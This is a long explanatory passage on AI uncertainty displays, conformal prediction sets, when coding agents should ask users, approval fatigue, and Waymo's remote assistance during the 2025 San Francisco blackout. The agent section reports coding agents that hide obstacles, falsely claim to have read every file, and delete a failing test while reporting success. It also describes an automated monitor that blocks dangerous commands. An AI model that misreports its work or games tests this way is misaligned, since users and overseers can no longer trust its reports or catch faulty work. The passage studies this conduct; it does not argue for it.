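The researchers then looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's probability, with "not sure" on low-probability answers and "sure" on high-probability ones. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

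But matched hedges did not improve the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across those experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income task, people could recognise a weak answer but didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one.

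### Where the doubt appears

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among several safe ones, and a single hedge or percentage can't show which claim is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

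The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions:

- The first group saw the answer alone.
- The second also saw one bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.
- The third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a central claim linked to the points for and against it, and an uncertainty figure for each.
- The fourth saw single words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

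| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning diagram | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Acceptance gap (points) | 31 | 22 | 30 | 31 |
| Final accuracy | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Marking the AI's uncertainty on single words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, a statistically significant increase. But agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the gap between the two stayed the same and accuracy didn't improve. Villavicencio and colleagues think the marks reassured people about individual parts of an answer. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it visual noise.

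The reasoning diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced how often participants checked outside sources. They clicked a link on 32% of questions with it, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself, although its uncertainty figures came from the same model as the answer.

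The remaining searches seem to have been better targeted. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people without a display showed no significant difference. The better targeting didn't make people more accurate, though. The answers were hard to check, and one participant who reported verifying everything carefully got only half the questions right.

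The bar for the whole answer made people less sure of their own answers, as the diagram did, but it did not significantly affect agreement or outside checking. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how much the AI's correctness affected agreement, so the bar's smaller acceptance gap may be due to chance. The researchers deliberately did not calibrate most of the model's uncertainty figures or select answers for which the figures were accurate, so better figures might have had different effects.

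### Hedges on the right outputs

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (September 2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley separated the effect of a hedge from the quality of the signal behind it. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 tried to pick it out and place it on a board the person couldn't see. The researchers asked 210 other people to take that person's place and choose whether to accept each move, undo it, question it or give clearer instructions. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece in only 36% of these moves.

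| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

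With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Adding a precise description helped, even though it included no hedges, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges on about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones helped further, and people who saw them did about as well as those who could see the board.

No real system could place hedges this way, because doing so requires knowing which moves were wrong. The researchers therefore tried a method that a real system could use, in which the AI estimated how likely each piece was to be the intended one and a hedge was added when the probabilities were spread widely enough. This flagged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Flagging moves at random would have done almost as well, since 64% of all the moves were wrong.

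People took these hedges about as seriously as the accurate ones. They accepted right moves 49% of the time when the moves were hedged, compared with 87% for the same moves without hedges. They accepted wrong moves that the AI had failed to flag slightly more often than when it gave no hedges at all (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a good sign. This group's acceptance gap was smaller than that of the group that saw only descriptions. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that misplaced hedges can cancel much of the benefit of a good description.

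Language models usually rank their answers better than this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a typical AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Even so, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

The same limit applies if the model hedges those answers instead of discarding them. Out of 100 answers, it would hedge about 23 of the 25 wrong ones but also at least 38 of the 75 right ones, so more than 60% of the hedged answers would be right. A reader who replaced every hedged answer would need to be right more often than that to benefit. Someone guessing would not be, so displayed doubt is most useful to people who can look up the answer or who know something the AI doesn't.

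### Matching the display to the task

Information that helps people check an answer can be more useful than a measure of doubt, depending on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several displays on logic questions from a law school admission test and on visual puzzles in which people complete a pattern. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

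For the logic questions, 80 people saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one kind of support:

| Display | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89% | 48% | 73% |

When people saw the probabilities, they corrected a few more wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone, but they also rejected more right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When they saw the AI's own explanation, they corrected more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones than with the probabilities. The explanation was the only display with which people beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, though they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

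Explanations did not have this advantage on the visual puzzles, which the researchers gave to 100 other people. Participants solved 25% of them without AI and between 54% and 61% with it. Average accuracy was highest when people saw probabilities, but no display was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People who saw the AI's written explanation corrected 16% of its wrong answers, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, but with 20 people per group this difference could be due to chance.

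In a separate study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answer and then an explanation. The answer raised accuracy on visual puzzles from 37% to 50%. The explanation left accuracy about the same, at 49%, but made people more confident.

One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that readers can check a written argument against a written question line by line, but can't easily check a description of a visual pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different AI models for the two tasks and, within the visual task, different models for the explanations and the probabilities.

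The probabilities were more useful in an automatic rule than when shown to people. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 70% if the system had kept the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next, and had otherwise used the person's. Accuracy was 61% when people saw the probabilities and made every decision. The 70% estimate uses answers people had already given, so a live test could turn out differently.

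Another way to display uncertainty is to show people several AIs' answers so they can see whether the AIs agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 348 people, who predicted incomes, reoffending and whether one person would want to date another again. Participants made their own prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then decided. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Three AIs led to more accurate decisions than one, but five gave no further improvement. Unanimous advice encouraged people to rely on the AIs too much, a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement confused people.

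How likely a unanimous answer is to be right depends on whether the AIs' errors are independent. When three AIs are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their unanimous answers are right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same errors. The AIs in this experiment had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably not independent, but participants who saw three matching answers had no way to judge that.

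Such mixed results are common. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven studies reported that an intervention made people better at relying on the AI only when it was right, five reported harm, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, who often have little knowledge of their own to rely on. Experts might use the same displays better, or they might reject more good advice.

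### Lists of possible answers

A system can also express doubt by offering a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the right one with a stated frequency. *Conformal prediction* builds such lists from the scores of almost any existing model. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method.

The developer first runs the model on $n$ held-out cases with known labels. For each case, the developer calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label, so a high score means that the model did badly. If the lists may miss the right label in a share $\alpha$ of cases, the cutoff $\hat q$ is the score in position

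$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the list contains every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than $\hat q$.

Suppose a program lists possible names for the object in a photograph, and the list should include the right name at least 80% of the time. Nine held-out photographs give scores of 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30, 0.42, 0.58, 0.80 and 0.93. The cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, 0.80, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The list therefore includes every name with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

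| Photograph | Kettle | Jug | Teapot | Vase | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85% | 10% | 3% | 2% | Kettle |
| Odd angle | 45% | 35% | 12% | 8% | Kettle, jug |
| Dark | 30% | 28% | 24% | 18% | Kettle, jug, teapot |

If the new photograph is the same kind of case as the nine held-out ones, the score for its right name is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among theirs. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than the cutoff and the right name is on the list, which gives the 80% guarantee. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, though a poor model will produce longer lists. The 80% is an average over all photographs, so lists for dark ones may miss the right name more often. With this simple score, the list is empty if no name reaches 20%.

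Cresswell and colleagues tested such lists in a randomised trial with three tasks: naming objects photographed from difficult angles, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal lists, which varied in length. The researchers set the two kinds of list to contain the right label about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

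| Task | Model's top label right | Right label among top three | Right label on conformal list | Average length of conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 95% | 94% | 1.7 |
| Emotions | 67% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Names | 91% | 98% | 98% | 1.8 |

In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with the conformal lists than with the fixed lists of three. The conformal lists left out more wrong options when the model was confident, and people could see from their length when the model was unsure. People weren't always faster with the conformal lists than with no help.

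The trial had no group that saw only the model's top label with a confidence score, so it doesn't show that a list is better than a number. A list also leaves out how likely each label is. In the example above, probabilities of 45% and 35% for a kettle and a jug give the same list as probabilities of 70% and 21%, although the two labels are much closer in the first case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to use such a list, whereas decision theory does supply a rule for using calibrated probabilities.

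### When people must choose from the list

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people could choose a label that wasn't on the list. Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that experts should have to choose from the list, and developed a way to search for the value of $\alpha$ that makes the expert most accurate. The first tests used simulated experts, according to Cresswell and colleagues. Straitouri and Rodriguez then ran a trial with real people, comparing those who had to choose from the list with those who could go outside it.

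Forcing people to choose from a list prevents some errors and causes others. The list might include the right name for 94 of 100 photographs. People who are free to go outside it might do so wrongly for eight of those 94, and find the right name for two of the other six. Forcing them to use the list loses those two correct answers but could recover up to eight. An expert who wrongly leaves the list only twice, and finds the right name for five of the other six, does better without the restriction.

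Forcing people to choose from the system's list also gives the system part of the decision, since it has already ruled out most labels. The lists in the object task averaged 1.68 labels, so unless some were empty, at least 32% of them must have contained only one. In those cases, a forced choice would have left the person nothing to decide.

Whoever sets $\alpha$ therefore decides how much choice the person keeps. A higher $\alpha$ gives shorter lists and leaves more decisions to the system, but more lists will lack the right answer. In the example with 100 photographs, even a perfect expert would get six wrong, and anyone who saw only the final choices would count all six as the expert's errors.

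## Software agents that stop to ask their user

A software agent may make hundreds of decisions before anyone looks at its work, whereas a person choosing from a prediction set makes one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. A programmer might ask an agent to rebuild a website's login page and not look at the work until it has changed forty files.

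When an agent is unsure, it can proceed on an assumption, ask the user, or stop and report what blocked it. A chatbot that doesn't know a fact can say so, whereas an agent often builds later work on an earlier guess. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 67%.

### Doubts about wishes and doubts about results

An agent may be unsure what the user wants or whether an action will work. "Remove the old customers" could mean hiding them from a list or deleting their records, and the user knows which. The user probably can't say whether a database upgrade will break the payment page, but the agent can find out by trying it on a copy.

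Some actions, such as emailing ten thousand customers, can't be tried out first. An agent that asks before sending is seeking permission rather than information. The user's "yes" means they accept the risk, but it doesn't make the email any more likely to be right.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting. Let $z$ be what the user wants, $p$ the agent's beliefs about it, $\ell(a,z)$ the cost of taking action $a$, and $c$ the cost of the question. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

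$$\min_a \mathbb{E}_p[\ell(a,z)]-\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[\min_a \ell(a,z)\bigr]>c$$

The first term is the expected loss from acting on the best available assumption, and the second is the expected loss if the agent learns the answer before acting. The difference is the *value of information*. It is zero when every answer would lead to the same action, as with the radiologist whose opinion couldn't change a recall.

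Suppose a user tells an agent to "switch the dates to the European format". The agent assigns an 80% probability to the user wanting to change only the dates on screen, and 20% to the user wanting to change the dates stored in the database too. A wrong choice means an hour of rework, while answering a question takes the user five minutes. If the agent proceeds on the more likely interpretation, the expected rework is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. That is more than five minutes, so the agent should ask. The table shows the same calculation with other numbers.

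| Situation | Cost of proceeding | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, 60 minutes to redo | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| 95% sure, 60 minutes to redo | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Proceed |
| 80% sure, 10 minutes to redo | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Proceed |
| 80% sure, 60 minutes to redo, user's answer wrong one time in ten | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | Ask, barely |

If a wrong guess would mean an hour of rework and the user answers reliably, the break-even confidence is 92%, and the agent should ask when its confidence is lower. This is Chow's rule with a question to the user in place of a review. The last row shows that a question quickly loses its value when the user answers carelessly.

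The safest assumption may differ from the most likely one. For example, mistakenly changing stored dates might take five hours to undo, while mistakenly leaving them alone would waste one hour. If the agent is 80% sure that the user wants the dates changed, the expected loss is 60 minutes for changing them and 48 minutes for leaving them alone. An agent that can't reach its user should therefore leave them alone.

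Questions are also more useful early, because an answer can't save work that the agent has already done on a misreading of the request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. If this reduced the time lost to a question from five minutes to one, the break-even confidence would rise from 92% to 98%, and the agent should ask more often.

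### Benchmarks with missing instructions

The rule requires probabilities for the different readings, which an agent can estimate with an ensemble. ClarifyGPT (Mu et al., 2024) has a model write several programs from the same instruction and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the instruction is probably ambiguous, and the system asks the user to clarify it. Like semantic entropy, the method misses a wrong assumption that every attempt shares.

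*CONTRA* (2026) compares ClarifyGPT with a newer method that looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. Agents may ask up to five questions per task on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that match a missing detail it hasn't already asked about. Questions about the complete tasks lower precision, so an agent that asked one question per task could score at most 84%.

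An agent could get high precision by asking only about the most obvious gaps, so *ClarEval* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents, also measures how many of the missing technical constraints an agent brings up before it starts coding. The test penalizes redundant questions too.

Neither of these measures accounts for how much damage a wrong assumption would do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies the potential damage in 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in running computer systems. Each family has versions with a clearer or vaguer goal, a clearer or vaguer target, and a larger or smaller "blast radius" (how much a mistake could affect). For example, an instruction to restart "the server" has a vague target if there are two servers. The correct safe action stays the same across the versions in a family.

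Across five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was vague. Signs that a mistake would do wider damage had only a weak effect. Under the value-of-information rule, this effect should have been strong, because the same doubt is worth a question when a mistake would take down a company's payments but may not be when it would spoil a scratch file. When answering factual questions, GPT-5 mini was similarly insensitive to the penalty for errors.

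### How often Claude Code stops

Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Unlike in a benchmark, the gaps in these users' instructions weren't known. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more as tasks got harder, but their interruptions rose more slowly than its questions.

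These were the most common reasons for Claude Code to stop in a sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages):

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
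| To get approval before acting | 11% |

At least the 13%, and probably much of the 35%, involved doubts about what the user wanted. When users interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of those cases, it may have been worth the agent asking a question first.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. An agent that asked at random would also ask more on tasks with more steps. To judge the questions, researchers would need to know how often the answers changed what the agent did. Claude itself also classified the tasks and reasons, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

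Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would raise interruptions without any change in how they supervise.

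### Obstacles missing from the report

Users can step in only if they notice that something has gone wrong, and an agent that can't finish a task doesn't always tell them. In November 2026, OpenAI tested its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and found them about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most measures. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz finds even the unchanged scores discouraging, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

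Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce how often the models fail to report obstacles, so a company that builds its own agent on these models may need to write similar instructions.

Other companies' models have related problems. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each agent's final report with a log of the files it had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

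Out of 100 such runs, then, about 33 are complete, 13 are incomplete with a report that mentions the gap, and 53 are incomplete with a report that doesn't. When a report mentions no gap, the review is still probably incomplete, as it is for 53 out of 86 such reports. Runs with false claims of coverage missed the researchers' planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

Serious cases seem to be rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, an agent that had to update a program's tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since Zhang counted only severe cases and most real tasks don't involve reading a whole collection of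 files.

When an agent doesn't report an obstacle, the user has no sign that the work is worth checking. Suppose an agent finishes 100 tasks, 20 of them faulty because it met an obstacle and worked around it badly. If it reports all 20, the user can check those and sign off on the other 80. If it reports only five, the user signs off on 95 tasks, 15 of them faulty. The user would have to check all 95 to find those 15, because the reports don't show which ones are faulty.

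### Approving without reading

Many agents also ask for permission before individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Nearly all the commands may have been safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command.

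Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. A needless request therefore takes a minute of the user's time and also makes them less likely to read the next one. The problem gets worse when requests outnumber the people who answer them, as can happen with driverless cars.

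A separate program that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The human reviewers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding them would have helped very little. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team users. The program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Cursor, a competing coding tool, has a similar feature that interrupts the user in only about 7% of the chats that use it.

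Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the software developer Simon Willison also thinks auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Plans are rarer and contain more to object to. Users can also check a plan against what they want, whereas approving a command often means judging whether it is safe, which many users can't easily do.

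Someone who approves most requests unread has made the decision only if they would have answered a different request differently. By that test, users do decide on plans, but they mostly don't decide on commands. 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command as they had approved harmless ones, so their approval added almost nothing to the agent's choice of action.

Someone who turns off approvals knowing what the agent could then do, and who watches its work, has decided in advance, when choosing the agent, the task and how much to let it do. A bank does the same when it sets one threshold for thousands of cheques. This doesn't apply to someone who keeps approvals on and clicks "yes" out of habit. They chose to review every action and then reviewed none, so they have authorised the actions without deciding on them. Even a careful reader can decide only on what the agent discloses, so whoever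 signed off on the converted tests after reading that report hadn't agreed to delete one.

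## Driverless cars that wait for a remote human

A driverless car that waits for a human's reply may be stopped in an intersection, unlike a coding agent, which can wait without getting in anyone's way. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 3,000 driverless cars in six US cities in February 2026 and sold more than 400,000 rides a week. When a car can't confidently interpret what it sees, it can send a question to a person in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines, a process called *remote assistance*. Many of the answers came too late in San Francisco in December 2025, and one answer in Austin three weeks later was wrong.

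### A question from the car

Waymo explained the procedure in a letter that Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published along with replies from six other companies:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could safely go on without help.
2. The request goes to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The agent sends back a fact or a suggestion, on average within seconds of the request.
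4. The software uses the reply or rejects it, and the agent moves on to the next car.

The software stays in control throughout and, by Waymo's account, resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean. Others are for a path around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that path.

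Remote agents only watch cars that have asked for help, and they don't steer them. Waymo has a tool that would let specialist staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company had never used it outside training.

Waymo's software treats a remote agent's answer as only one more input, a point the company makes in the title of *Advice, not control* (2026). The deferral rule for breast screening instead lets the radiologist's answer stand.

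About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. This works only if few cars need an agent at the same moment, so the number of agents a fleet needs depends directly on how often its cars request help. None of the seven companies told Markey how often that happens, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo argued, perhaps correctly, that the raw number of requests isn't material to judging how well its software performs.

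### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asked a remote human agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and didn't move until the agent replied. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company added these checks out of caution when its service was new.

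Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission almost six weeks later. Its cars met the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion.

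Mass Transit (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire. Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later and began parking the cars or calling them back. It announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025), and resumed service the next day.

City officials gave their account at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, compared this with the 30 seconds that he said state law requires. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for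 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo hasn't said how long its cars typically stood still. Its filing gives only the number of stops that lasted at least two minutes, and at the hearing its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### How many cars stalled

Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported in January. Since its release, people have used the figure in different ways. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. The published numbers fit together once it is clear what each of them counts:

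| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Cars that drove in the blackout area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to go on |
| 63 | Times that someone had to retrieve a car by hand |
| 2 | Cars that police, firefighters or other first responders moved |

The 1,593 stops average about two per car, so some cars must have stalled more than once. The number of different cars that stalled isn't public, but it is at most 829. The 63 retrievals are 4% of the stops, which agrees with Waymo's statement that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of stops.

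In its filing, Waymo lists causes other than dark signals for some of these stops, including heavy traffic and erratic drivers. It also says it can't be sure a car needed help without reviewing each stop. But the count leaves out every wait of less than two minutes.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the company told the regulator that they had coped in the vast majority of situations. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. But a success rate per crossing is a poor measure of the harm, because a car that stands in a lane for ten minutes also stops everyone behind it.

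The figure of about 70 agents is from February 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports the same number from the March hearing, although SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to give the ratio of agents to cars. Waymo hasn't said how many agents were on duty on the evening of the blackout, and those who were also had to serve its other cities.

### When all the cars ask at once

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a team can run out of people. The average number of busy agents is

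$$\text{busy agents}=\text{cars}\times\frac{\text{time per answer}}{\text{time between questions}}$$

Suppose each of the 829 cars asks a question every ten minutes and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer. These rates are invented, and the 829 cars weren't all on the road at the same time. The questions would keep about 41 agents busy (829 × 0.5 / 10). If the cars asked every five minutes instead, about 83 agents would be busy, more than Waymo has on duty worldwide.

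At the lower rate, each car needs an agent 5% of the time. A team of 70 is more than enough if the cars need help independently of one another, meaning that a blocked lane for one car doesn't make a car across town any more or less likely to be stuck. The number of cars needing an agent at once would then stay between about 29 and 54 for 95% of the time and almost never reach 70.

A blackout removes this protection because it makes every car unsure at once, so cars that ask few questions no longer offset those that ask many. If all of them start asking twice as often, the average rises to 83. The queue eventually stops growing only because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask another question. With 70 agents, each question would take about 85 seconds from request to reply, and about 200 cars would be standing still at any moment. If the questions were also harder, so that an agent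 needed a minute for each instead of half a minute, the delay would be about five times as long, at more than seven minutes, and about 510 cars would be standing still.

Each car followed a rule that was sensible for a single car. Suppose crossing wrongly does 100 units of harm and waiting ten seconds for an agent does 1. A car that is 95% sure should ask, since crossing without help has an expected harm of 5 units. If the reply takes seven minutes and the car is blocking an intersection, waiting might do 20 units of harm, and a car that is 95% sure should cross. The confidence threshold Waymo had set for quick replies was therefore too high once replies became slow. Each further question also lengthened the wait for all the other cars, which no single car's calculation included.

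In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which agents answered could matter as much as their speed. An agent who answers the fifth car in a line can't get it moving until somebody answers the first. Sam Gebler, who heads the local firefighters' union, described the same effect in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), saying that if the first car in a long line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, and that this can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone.

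Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo's timeline partly supports his criticism about suspending service, since the company kept running for almost an hour after the requests surged. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, said at the hearing that the company didn't immediately cancel trips or pause the service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

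### What Waymo changed

Waymo added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. It also added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that in a regional outage the company can now inform the fleet, and cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

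Marking the region addresses the cause of the overload. All the cars were unsure for the same reason, so one piece of information can replace thousands of separate questions. But that one decision then applies to every car in the area. An agent who misjudges a single intersection endangers the people there, but if the fleet-wide instruction makes cars proceed when they should wait at some unusual junction, no agent will be looking at it.

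The fix addresses only one of the causes that can affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, crowds and traffic around San Francisco's fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars. Several ran out of battery power, and tow trucks couldn't reach them. Clearing the cars took two hours, according to a city letter cited in The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo attributed the trouble to several factors, and it isn't clear whether a shortage of agents was one of them. Mayor Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can handle major events before deploying them.

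A more general safeguard would be to limit how long a car may wait. After a minute without a reply, for example, it could go back to treating the signal as a four-way stop, or move out of the lane if it can. Smith has long asked what Waymo's cars do while they wait. Waymo calls its system Level 4 on the industry's scale, which means it handles all the driving within its area and brings itself to safety if something fails, while a Level 3 system may rely on a human to take over. Smith says Level 3 is arguably the better description if a car just pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't.

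### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, described what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

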